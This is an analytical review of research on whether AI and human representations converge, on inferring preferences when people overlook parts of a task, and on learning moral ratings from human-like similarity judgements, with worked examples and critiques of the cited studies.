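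*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence of matching structure across text, vision, audio and neural signals. In one study, a program matched new words to new pictures using only their similarity to words and pictures that were already paired. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90% with 83. In another, researchers matched image classes to words without any known pairs and classified 51.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% by chance. Some matches are much weaker. Word similarities from two older language models had average correlations of only 0.057 and 0.086 with similarities in listeners' brain responses to the same words.

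Ramidi and Scharp accept that there is a shared structure but reject the Platonic explanation. All the data come from people on Earth, so the structure may reflect human brains, human surroundings or the algorithms that produce the representations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain it without the data. If human data are the cause, models should learn human concepts for the things people photograph and write about. There is less reason to expect this of a system that learns by playing against itself or from scientific instruments.

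### Problems with the similarity scores

Some of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can get higher similarity scores even if their representations are unrelated. One cause is width, because several common measures give unrelated representations high scores when the representations contain many numbers and the test set is small. The other is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models offer 2,304, so the deeper pair has many more chances of a lucky match.

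To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the test items so that, for example, images no longer went with their own captions. They recalculated the score many times, repeating the search for the best pair of layers each time. They then found the threshold τ that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, and replaced the original score s with

max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0].

If the original score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the corrected score is only about 0.17.

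They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following Huh and colleagues' original procedure. With linear CKA, a measure that takes all the similarities in a test set into account, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With a measure based on nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Better models therefore increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but they don't agree on the distances between those neighbours, and there is little evidence that they arrange the whole collection in the same way. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

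The difference matters because rules often depend on broad categories. Two models might both place wolves next to dogs, but only one might place wolves and dogs nearer to sheep than to snowdrifts. Many vision models had a similar weakness before retraining with AligNet.

Even the neighbours match only in part. The highest agreement between language and vision models that Huh and colleagues report is 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means the models disagree about more than eight in ten neighbours. The score is still well above chance. Gröger and colleagues calculate that unrelated representations would score k/(n − 1) on average before any search for the best layers, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the disagreement is noise or a real difference.

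*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that matches between patterns may be partly spurious, and that a match alone does not show what the patterns represent. It recommends studying how systems use their representations in tasks.

### Comparing concepts in language models and people

Language models often group everyday objects much as people do. Ramidi and Scharp describe a 2025 study in which Du and colleagues compared people's odd-one-out choices with those of two older models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. For people and for each model, the researchers found 66 dimensions that accounted for the choices. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as whether an object relates to animals. They also resembled the human dimensions and activity in brain areas that specialise in faces and places. This is good evidence of shared concepts for common objects,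 but the task leaves out actions, intentions and most of what people argue about.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared how language models and people trade compression against detail in their concepts. The concept "bird", for example, usefully groups robins with penguins but leaves out the fact that robins can fly and penguins can't. The models' broad categories were similar to people's, but the models compressed more strongly and captured finer distinctions less well, such as how typical a robin is as a bird. A model may therefore sort objects into the right groups but miss differences within a group that affect what people want.

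People and models may also differ in how they reuse what they have learned. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a virtual room that has seven levers and a locked door. A player has 30 attempts to find three ways of opening the door, each of which requires pushing two levers in the right order. In one version, a single lever unlocks three others, any of which opens the door. In the other, any of three levers unlocks the same final lever, which opens the door. Players who understand one room should find another with the same structure easier to solve, even though its levers have different positions and colours.

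The table shows the average number of attempts without and with experience of a similar room. The models received everything as text.

| | Without experience | With experience | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 20.66 | 13.85 | −33.0% |
| **Gemini-3-Flash** | 9.08 | 7.33 | −19.3% |
| **Claude-4.5-Sonnet** | 15.74 | 12.92 | −17.9% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 19.35 | 17.32 | −10.5% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 15.77 | 17.43 | +10.5% |

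Only the improvements for people and Gemini were statistically significant. People found even their first solution faster in the new room, whereas the models improved only from the second solution onwards, if at all. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people can use an abstract structure immediately in a new setting, but models first have to connect it to that setting.

The comparison has weaknesses. The people had played in the earlier room, but the models only read a list of its solutions. Gemini had less room for improvement because it was already more than twice as fast as people. The experiment also measures only behaviour, so a model might represent the structure but fail to use it. Stronger models released since then may do better. Still, the results show that a system can outperform people at a task while handling its structure differently, so high performance does not establish that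 the gap has closed.

### What convergence would establish

Even if the Platonic hypothesis is right and models converge on an accurate picture of the world, people might not share that picture. Huh and colleagues expect two representations to agree only up to a limit, which depends on their shared information and the capacity of each. If people have less information or capacity than models, better models could keep growing more alike while their agreement with people stopped rising. Many machines would then share M−H, but it would be no smaller. This would have some benefit, since explaining a concept in one model would help people understand the others.

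We can also infer little about superhuman knowledge from agreement on wolves and sheep. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, and expect that specialised systems, such as one that predicts protein structures, may find their own shortcuts. AlphaGo, which played the puzzling move 37, was also specialised. General models now work at the edge of human knowledge too, where people may have no concept for a model to converge on, and reading out what such a model knows is a separate problem.

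Even a system whose concepts matched ours perfectly could use its concept of harm either to avoid harming people or to harm them more effectively. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the abilities to interpret an abstract value, recognise it in concrete events, and use it to guide decisions. Studies of representational similarity are mainly relevant to the first two.

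Wentworth's plan for alignment reflects this distinction. Researchers would first search an AI's internal concepts for a suitable goal, and then redirect the system towards it. Natural abstractions would help with the search, but researchers would still need a way to redirect the system. A commenter on *The Plan* doubts that even the search would succeed, because concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work and may not come naturally to an AI. The natural abstraction hypothesis is more plausible for the things people care about, such as other people and trees, than for how people care about them.

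## Inferring what a person wants when the person overlooks part of the scene

A machine can misread people because it represents a scene better than they do. If someone walks past an unlocked shortcut they don't know about, an observer who assumes they know about it will infer that they dislike it. This problem arises in *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that look for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour.

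Knowing a person's reward function is more useful than copying their behaviour, because the reward function also applies in new situations. Rane and colleagues (2023) give the example of a machine that sees someone avoid spinach at home. If it infers that the person dislikes spinach, it can also predict what they will order in a restaurant.

To get from actions back to rewards, the method needs a model of how people plan. The usual model assumes that people choose the best available actions, apart from random slips, and that they plan with the true layout of the world. A transition function T describes this layout by giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For an observed route ζ, which is a series of states and actions, the standard inference is

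P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) P(R) / P(ζ), with P(ζ | R) = ∏ π_{R,T}(a_t | s_t).

Here π_{R,T}(a | s) is the probability that someone who wants R and plans with T takes action a in state s. The second formula multiplies these probabilities over all steps of the route.

### Construals

People rarely plan with everything in front of them. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call the simplified version of a task with which a person actually plans a *construal*. In their model, a construal c is a subset of the causes and effects in the task, such as "walking into the couch stops me". Its value is

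VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the plan that looks best under the construal, U(π_c) is how well this plan works in the real world, and |c| is the number of causes and effects to keep in mind.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) illustrates the trade-off with a driver who wants to overtake a car while a second car is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the roadside. Ignoring the second car could cause a crash, but the driver can ignore the parked car to make planning easier without making the plan worse, so the best construal contains only the two moving cars.

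To test whether people simplify in this way, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles the model predicted they would include. In a later experiment, some obstacles were far from the best path but important for choosing it. People tended to remember these and forget the irrelevant ones, as the model predicted.

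These experiments mostly concern things that it is sensible to overlook. By the same standard, overlooking a door that leads to something you badly want is a mistake. Rane and colleagues therefore adapted mazes from Ho's later study of how rigidly people stick to simplifications they have learned.

### Alice and the unlocked buildings

In Rane and colleagues' main example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a small bakery to a fast-food shop. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't know about this route, so she goes to the fast-food shop. An observer who assumes she plans using the true layout will conclude she prefers the fast-food shop.

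The remedy is to infer the reward and the construal together. If T̃ is the layout with which Alice plans, the inference becomes

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(ζ), with P(ζ | R, T̃) = ∏ π_{R,T̃}(a_t | s_t).

Suppose the observer initially considers both preferences equally likely. When Alice thinks she can reach both shops, she walks to the one she prefers 90% of the time and to the other 10% of the time. When she thinks she can reach only the fast-food shop, she walks there 90% of the time and otherwise wanders off. The standard observer assumes that she knows about the unlocked building, so a walk to the fast-food shop has probability 0.1 if she prefers the bakery and 0.9 if she prefers fast food. After seeing one such walk, this observer is 90% sure that she prefers fast food.

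The joint observer also considers her equally likely to know about the building or to overlook it, which gives four combinations. The numbers are invented.

| Preference | Unlocked building | Prior | Probability of route | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bakery** | Knows | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| **Fast food** | Knows | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.32 |
| **Bakery** | Overlooks | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.32 |
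| **Fast food** | Overlooks | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.32 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.7, gives the posterior. The joint observer now gives fast food a probability of 64%, so it is still wrong but much less confident. One walk cannot narrow the possibilities further, because it fits three of the four combinations equally well.

Observing more walks helps if the walks differ. Suppose Alice repeats the first walk on another day, and on a third day finds a bakery that opens onto the street and goes in. The standard observer is again 90% sure that she prefers fast food, since she chose it on two of the three walks. The joint observer is now 82% sure that she prefers the bakery, because a person who wants the bakery but overlooks the building would have made these choices.

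This result depends on the prior. If the joint observer had initially assigned only a 5% probability to Alice overlooking unlocked buildings, it would assign the bakery a probability of 36% after the same three walks.

### What the bound establishes

Rane and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on the harm from ignoring construals. They compare two learners, one that takes the person's construal into account and one that assumes the true layout. The difference between the total rewards that the two learners earn is at most

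γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · d,

where γ is the discount factor, |R|max is the largest reward in absolute terms, and d measures the mismatch between T and T̃. To find d, take one action in one state, add up the absolute differences between the two layouts' probabilities for every possible next state, and use the action and state for which this sum is largest. It can be anything from 0 to 2.

With γ = 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the bound is 0.9 / 0.01 × d = 90d. A learner's total reward cannot exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 or fall below −10, so two learners can never differ by more than 20. The bound is therefore informative only if 90d is below 20, so d must be below about 0.22.

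| Person's mistake about a door | d | Bound | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opens 99% of the time, thinks always** | 0.02 | 1.8 | 20 |
| **Opens 90% of the time, thinks always** | 0.2 | 18 | 20 |
| **Always opens, thinks never** | 2 | 180 | 20 |

The last row is Alice's case, where the true layout puts her inside the building with certainty and the layout she has in mind leaves her outside with certainty. The bound of 180 is uninformative here because the difference can never exceed 20. The bound is useful only for small misjudgements of probability, but the paper is about people who miss a door altogether.

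The formula shows only that the upper limit on the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch, though Rane and colleagues infer that the risk itself does. An upper bound rules out losses above a certain size, but it doesn't show that large losses occur.

The bound comes from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, calls it tight and gives an example in which a loss occurs. One action leads to a place worth 1 per step and the other to a place worth −1. The good action sometimes fails in the demonstrator's world but always works in the learner's. The learner copies how often the demonstrator ends up in each place, so it deliberately goes to the bad place some of the time. This reduces its return by γ/(1 − γ) × d = 9d, a tenth of the bound. At d = 2 the loss would be 18, so a nearly maximal loss is possible in a world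 designed to produce one. Experiments are needed to find out how often such losses happen.

### The simulation and the study of 100 people

Rane and colleagues simulated Alice's problem in three grid mazes, where blue blocks stand for buildings and pale squares in them, called notches, are openings. The simulations combined two preferences, for a pink or a yellow goal, with two construals, in which the walker either uses notches or treats every block as solid. In the hard scenario, the walker preferred pink but didn't understand notches, so it reached pink in only one of the three mazes. The standard method confidently inferred that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink. When the walker understood notches, the two methods did equally well.

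The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised that notches were passable and whether that walker preferred pink. In the hard scenario, 70% got the preference right, compared with 98% or 99% in each of the other three. This is well above chance, but the other 30% made the same mistake as the standard method. The instructions told participants that walkers might not pay attention to notches and that a goal might therefore seem out of reach. The study therefore shows that people can use this explanation when told about it, but not that they would think of it themselves.

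People's average judgements of preference correlated at 0.970 with those of the joint method and at 0.757 with those of the standard method. Each correlation is based on only four points, one per scenario, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 0.13 to almost 1 for the joint method and from about −0.75 to almost 1 for the standard method. The correlations therefore can't establish that people reason more like the joint method. The hard scenario is better evidence, because most people's judgements there agreed with the joint method and not with the standard method.

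### Is concept alignment a prerequisite?

The title of Rane and colleagues' paper calls concept alignment a prerequisite for value alignment. Alice's case shows that ignoring someone's concepts can lead to the wrong values. It doesn't show that concept alignment is necessary, because it doesn't rule out every other way of getting the values right. The paper concludes more cautiously that without concept alignment, value alignment "may often be impossible".

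The joint observer succeeds without sharing Alice's construal. It keeps its own, more accurate map and treats hers as a separate hypothesis. It needs a model of her concepts, but it doesn't need to have the same concepts itself. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) defends a version of the prerequisite claim that allows for this, in which understanding requires that one party can process the other's representation without breakdown, but not that the two representations are identical.

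Many mismatches also do no harm. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person considered. For example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging, and a robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper pack with more peanuts infers a liking for high prices and fewer peanuts. The paper simulates five kinds of mismatch in small grid worlds, with 24 cases of each. The median loss was zero for every kind, because the robot's mistake usually didn't change what it did next. The average loss was 0.228 for the kind that includes Alice's case, in which the robot's list contains all the person's options plus a better one. The worst kind, in which the robot also leaves out some options the person did consider, had an average loss of 2.059 and a maximum of 24.7, and could lead the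 robot to believe the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues drew most of these option sets at random, so the median is weak evidence of how often real people would mislead the robot. When they simulated one plausible human habit, considering only routes that end at the goal, the robot's inferences were badly wrong and it lost 0.666.

An observer can learn some preferences from people who choose badly. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to treat a patient who may be ill. The observer tries to learn how the decision-maker weighs one kind of mistake against the other. The paper proves that the observer can identify this trade-off exactly even if the decision-maker is not optimal, and that this is easier when the decisions are more uncertain. But the observer already knows what the two mistakes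 are, and so already has the concepts that define the preference.

In Alice's case too, the simulated observer knew that there were two goals and only had to work out which one she preferred. An observer that couldn't tell a bakery from a fast-food shop could not have represented her preference, however well it understood doors. Robots that don't represent a feature people care about have the same problem. An observer that asked Alice which shop she liked better would still need the concept of a bakery, but it wouldn't need to know what she believes about the building.

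So the claim is stronger for the concepts that define a value than for the concepts a person plans with, which matter mainly when the observer has to infer what the person wants from their behaviour. Even for the concepts that define a value, agreement can be partial. Rane and colleagues (2024) point out that two people can talk about apples even if one associates "apple" with a sweet red fruit and the other with a tart green one. They also explain why asking doesn't fully solve the problem, citing the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or a stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the linguist observes fits all three.

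Experiments on moral judgements suggest that similar representations make values easier to learn, which is a more modest claim than that they are necessary.

### Why shared concepts are not enough

Even an observer with a perfect model of someone's concepts can get that person's values wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. The smoker overlooks nothing, but an observer who assumes that the behaviour reflects what the smoker wants will infer that the smoker prefers to smoke.

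Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where the planner p turns a reward function R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, which many different pairs can produce. Alice may like the bakery and plan sensibly, hate it and plan so perversely that she always does what she likes least, or want nothing and act out of fixed habit.

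Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, perverse Alice is about as simple as sensible Alice, since her description only adds two minus signs. Alice the creature of habit is simpler than any realistic account of her wishes and biases. More observations don't help either, because the result holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Joint inference over reward and construal works only because it assumes that people plan sensibly within their construals. That assumption is reasonable for a walk to get coffee, but the observer has to start with it and can't learn it from the walk.

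Small errors about the construal may also matter more than the bound suggests. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the transition function, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be close to the true one. Suppose an observer thinks an action has two equally likely outcomes. A reward of 1,000 for one and −1,000 for the other then averages zero, so adding it to the inferred reward function would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged. If the true probabilities are 51% and 49%, the same addition is worth 20 on average each time the action is taken, which may outweigh everything the person wants.

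This is consistent with Viano and colleagues' bound, which concerns how well a learner performs in its own environment when rewards depend only on the current state. Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred reward function ranks all possible behaviours correctly, in the worst case across all reward functions. They note that ruling out some reward functions in advance may avoid the problem, as long as the true one remains. The ranking matters when the learner moves to a new environment, which is the main reason for inferring rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that even with a correct model of the person, the standard methods can leave too much ambiguity to guarantee good behaviour in new environments.

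A more basic objection, from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), is that preferences change with context and derive from other standards, and are therefore a poor target for alignment even when a machine infers them correctly. For example, an assistant that knows which shop Alice prefers still has to know what a good assistant should do given that preference.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

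People routinely use a single action to infer both what someone knows and what they want. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) describes someone who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. This suggests that they knew the Mexican truck was there and preferred it.

Evans and colleagues built a model that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and weakness of will together. In one example, a walker takes a longer route to a vegetarian café. The walker may be avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or may have wanted noodles without knowing that the noodle shop was closed. The model keeps both explanations, and human judges also offered a range of explanations. With few observations, the right result is often a list of possibilities.

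Banerjee and colleagues tried to infer what drivers ignore. They simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice, then applied a standard method that could explain the driving in other ways, including through a special reward for driving on ice. The fit was still poor. The simulated driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted model mostly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. An observer can tell from a fit this bad that something is wrong. Alice's case is more dangerous in this respect, because a liking for fast food explains her walk perfectly and the observer has no reason to suspect a mistake.

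Their own method estimates how strongly a driver tends to ignore each kind of object. In the simple driving world, it recovered the tendencies for ice and cones well, but not for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that even a driver inclined to ignore parked cars usually attends to them, so the tendency has little effect on behaviour. In ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded driving, the method recovered the tendencies of 215 simulated drivers from the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving each. It has not yet been tested on real drivers, and it assumes that the observer already knows the reward function, which is what Alice's observer was trying to find out.

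The method also has to add up the probabilities of all possible construals, which is feasible only if someone can list them. In a scene with 15 vehicles, a driver might be attending to any of 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets, and each further vehicle doubles the number. Banerjee and colleagues kept the traffic experiment manageable by assuming that each driver watches exactly one other vehicle, which leaves 15 construals. Rane and colleagues needed only two construals, and they accept that a hard-coded list would be insufficient in real settings.

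Language models can generate candidates when no one has written a list. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes 20 hypotheses about a person's preferences from a description of their workplace, and the system then updates the probability of each as the person acts. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely an action would be for someone with a given goal and belief. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot uses a language model to predict what its human partner would do under each possible goal, and compares the predictions with what the partner does. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes AutoToM, a system that automatically chooses which beliefs, goals and perceptions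 to include in the calculation.

These systems make longer lists of hypotheses, but a longer list can still omit the right one. If no hypothesis includes the possibility that Alice thinks the building is locked, the calculation will divide all the probability among wrong explanations, and may assign a very high probability to one of them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops an approach called *covering* for cases in which the exact form of a person's beliefs is unknown. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could look for choices that seem unrealistic given the options it thinks the person had, and then check those options with the person. Asking Alice one question about the building would settle what she believes about it, while observing many more of her walks might not.

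## Learning moral judgements from human and machine similarity ratings

An assistant that learns someone's values from feedback should not have to try every bad action to learn to avoid it. If a robot steals sweets and its owner objects, it should learn not to steal a purse either. To do so, it must treat the two thefts as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether agents learn values better when their similarity judgements resemble people's. They conclude that the resemblance helps but is not sufficient. Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, cite the experiment in support of the stronger claim that human-like representations are a prerequisite for value alignment.

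### How a kernel carries a judgement to a new action

Each agent in the experiment uses a fixed similarity matrix as its *kernel* and has no other information about what the actions are. It predicts a new action's rating from the ratings of actions it has tried, giving more weight to those the matrix lists as more similar to the new one.

Suppose people give 10 out of 100 to stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and 80 to paying for a coffee. (The ratings and similarities in this example are invented.) The method treats zero as neutral, so we subtract 50 from each rating, which leaves −40 and 30. If the two actions have nothing in common, we predict a new action's adjusted rating by multiplying each of these numbers by the similarity between its action and the new one, then adding the results.

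The new action is refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. A person might give it a similarity of 0.7 to stealing and 0.1 to buying coffee. The prediction is then 0.7 × (−40) + 0.1 × 30 = −25, or 25 on the original scale. A machine that judges similarity by topic might reverse the two numbers, since taxis and coffee are both things people pay for. Its prediction would be 0.1 × (−40) + 0.7 × 30 = 17, or 67 on the original scale, which would mean that people approve of refusing to pay.

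Text models can make this kind of mistake. *Morality is Non-Binary* (2024) found no meaningful moral similarities in an off-the-shelf sentence model. After training on tweets with moral labels, the model captured such similarities, but it still placed fairness quite close to cheating, which concerns the same topic but has the opposite moral value.

Known actions may also resemble each other, and the agent should then avoid counting the same evidence twice. Wynn and colleagues work out a case in which the new action has the same similarity s to both known actions, and the known actions have similarity t to each other. The prediction is

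ŷ = s(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + t),

where y₁ and y₂ are the known ratings. Suppose the agent knows about stealing the quarter (−40) and about demanding that a taxi driver buy you dinner (−30). The table shows what it predicts for refusing to pay the fare.

| | s | t | Predicted rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The person's similarities** | 0.7 | 0.4 | 15 |
| **Old–new similarity wrong by 0.5** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 40 |
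| **Old–old similarity wrong by 0.5** | 0.7 | 0.9 | 24 |

The mistake about how the new action relates to the old ones shifts the prediction by 25 points, while an equally large mistake about the old actions shifts it by only 9. When an agent sees no resemblance between the new action and the old ones, its prediction moves towards the neutral 50, so it would rather cheat the driver than repeat either action it knows to be bad.

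This analysis measures error against the prediction of an agent with the person's own similarities, and that prediction may differ from the person's actual rating. Matching people's similarities therefore helps only if those similarities are a good guide to the value in question. Wynn and colleagues extend the result to any number of actions, but they assume that every new action is equally similar to every old one. Under this assumption, an agent would give all new actions the same rating, so the extension can't explain how an agent tells good new actions from bad ones.

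They also ran a simulation in which they computed a perfect similarity matrix from the moral scores themselves, then corrupted it by replacing some of the scores with random ones. Agents with more corrupted matrices earned lower rewards and made more immoral choices, which was almost inevitable because the original matrix contained the answers. The more informative result was that badly misaligned agents did worse than a standard method that learns about each action separately, so using a bad similarity matrix can be worse than using none.

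### Fifty actions and twenty language models

For the main experiment, the researchers adapted 50 short descriptions of actions from the justice section of ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios. The descriptions include "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Wear a scary costume to the costume party". Twenty people rated how ethical each action was from 0 to 100. Another 200 people rated the similarity of pairs of actions, which gave more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs.

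The agents' kernels came from 20 language models, all now old. For 16 of them, the researchers computed similarities from the models' embeddings. They asked the other four, all GPT models, to rate how related two actions were on a scale from 0 to 1. No model's similarities agreed closely with people's. The rank correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4 the highest.

Each agent learned from 25 of the actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it saw a random ten of them, chose one, and received a reward very close to people's average rating. It then chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback. Wynn and colleagues ran this 100 times per model and repeated it for nine other values, each with its own 20 raters. The table shows how strongly a model's agreement with people correlated with the agent's average reward and with the number of times it chose an action people had rated below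 50.

| Value | Learning: reward | Learning: choices below 50 | New actions: reward | New actions: choices below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Morality** | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| **Integrity** | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| **Loyalty** | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| **Social status** | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| **Compassion** | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| **Popularity** | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
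| **Honesty** | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| **Fairness** | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| **Enjoyability** | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| **Difficulty** | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

On new actions, agents with more human-like similarities did better for nine of the ten values. As the theory predicts, agreement with humans about the similarities between old and new actions mattered most. For morality, its correlation with reward was 0.77, compared with 0.50 for agreement about the old actions alone.

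The evidence for safer learning is weaker. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, agents with more human-like similarities made more choices rated below 50 while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that these were mostly actions just under the cutoff, and that the same agents made far fewer severely bad choices. The experiment also provides little evidence about learning quickly. With 1,000 steps and 25 actions, an agent could try each action 40 times, and the researchers doubt that a real user would give hundreds of rounds of feedback.

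They report p-values below 0.0001 for nearly all of these correlations. A correlation of 0.36 across 20 models could not be that significant, so they presumably counted each run separately. But all the runs for one model share the same similarity matrix, so there are only 20 independent cases. A further test provides better evidence. The researchers moved each model's matrix step by step towards the human one, and performance improved for every model. This makes it unlikely that the correlations merely reflect some other advantage of the better models.

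Difficulty was the exception. Wynn and colleagues suspect that how hard people find an action depends on their own abilities, so their difficulty ratings don't reflect a shared view. Another possible explanation is that people ignore difficulty when they judge whether two actions are alike, in which case their similarity ratings would contain no information about it.

A control experiment supports the second explanation in principle, because it shows that the best kernel depends on what the agent has to learn. The researchers rewarded agents for choosing actions with long descriptions and built a second kernel that treated descriptions of similar length as similar. The table gives the average reward out of 100, with the number of choices below 50 in brackets.

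| Similarities based on | Reward based on | Learning | New actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People's ratings** | Morality | 80.0 (38) | 71.3 (18) |
| **Text length** | Morality | 44.1 (594) | 51.6 (438) |
| **People's ratings** | Text length | 70.2 (72) | 48.3 (476) |
| **Text length** | Text length | 80.4 (31) | 44.3 (531) |

Human similarities were far better than the length kernel for learning morality, and the length kernel was better for learning length. On new actions, however, the length kernel did slightly worse than human similarities even for length, which the researchers attribute to a few unlucky splits of the actions. Text length is also a very weak comparison, so the control shows only that human similarities beat an irrelevant measure, not that they are the best ones for learning morality.

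The agents' similarities stayed fixed in all these experiments. Most AI systems can change their representations during training, so feedback might improve a bad representation or damage a good one.

Chat models may not need a kernel. When Wynn and colleagues gave nine of them the list of actions and past rewards as text, most averaged less than one immoral choice per run. Agreement with people's similarity ratings still correlated with reward, but only at 0.1. These models had already learned a great deal about what people approve of, so they had little left to learn from the task. A system can therefore avoid harmful choices in this test while agreeing only modestly with people about which actions are alike.

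### Whether similarity ratings already contain the moral judgement

People may rate stealing a quarter and cheating a taxi driver as similar *because* both are wrong. If so, the human similarity matrix contains some of the moral ratings the agent is supposed to learn, much as the simulated matrix did.

There is good evidence that people judge actions partly in this way. In *Social-affective features drive human representations of observed actions*, Dima, Tomita and colleagues (2022) had people arrange short videos of everyday actions by similarity, without telling them what criteria to use. Counting only what each group of features alone explained, social and emotional features, such as how pleasant an action seemed and how many people took part, explained more than twice as much of the arrangements as either visual features or action type. In a second experiment with other videos, the social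 and emotional features explained six times as much. *How people explain their own and others’ behavior* similarly found that people who sorted behaviours into piles put those of the same type and the same valence, positive or negative, close together.

A general sense of good and bad could underlie judgements of both pleasantness and morality, even though the two are different. It could also explain why one similarity matrix helped with values as different as integrity and popularity. Researchers could test this by removing the part of people's similarity ratings that differences in moral ratings predict and checking whether agreement on the rest still helps, which Wynn and colleagues did not do.

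The objection affects the interpretation of the experiment more than its practical use. If human similarity ratings help because they contain evaluations, then a machine with the same similarities has already absorbed some human values and uses the feedback only to learn which end of the scale is good. That would still make learning safer, but it would be misleading to call the representation a neutral starting point from which a machine could learn any set of values equally well.

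### Whose similarities to use

The raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the researchers averaged their answers. One of the actions was divorcing a wife because she doesn't clean the house every day, and opinions about that probably vary a good deal between countries.

This variation is harmless when people group actions in the same way but rate them differently, because each agent can use the same kernel and learn the ratings from its own user. A shared kernel causes problems when people group actions differently. To someone who eats everything, eating beef and eating pork are nearly the same action, while to an observant Muslim or Jew they are very different. An agent that used the first person's similarities would infer from the second person's approval of beef that they also approve of pork.

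Averaging the ratings does not solve this, and the average may match nobody's view. If half the raters give a pair of actions a similarity of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, the matrix will contain 0.5. Carelessness explains little of the disagreement between real raters. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people each question about animals and politicians twice. The same person's answers agreed 88% of the time, but two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree. Concepts of politicians varied more than concepts of animals, and moral concepts may well do so too.

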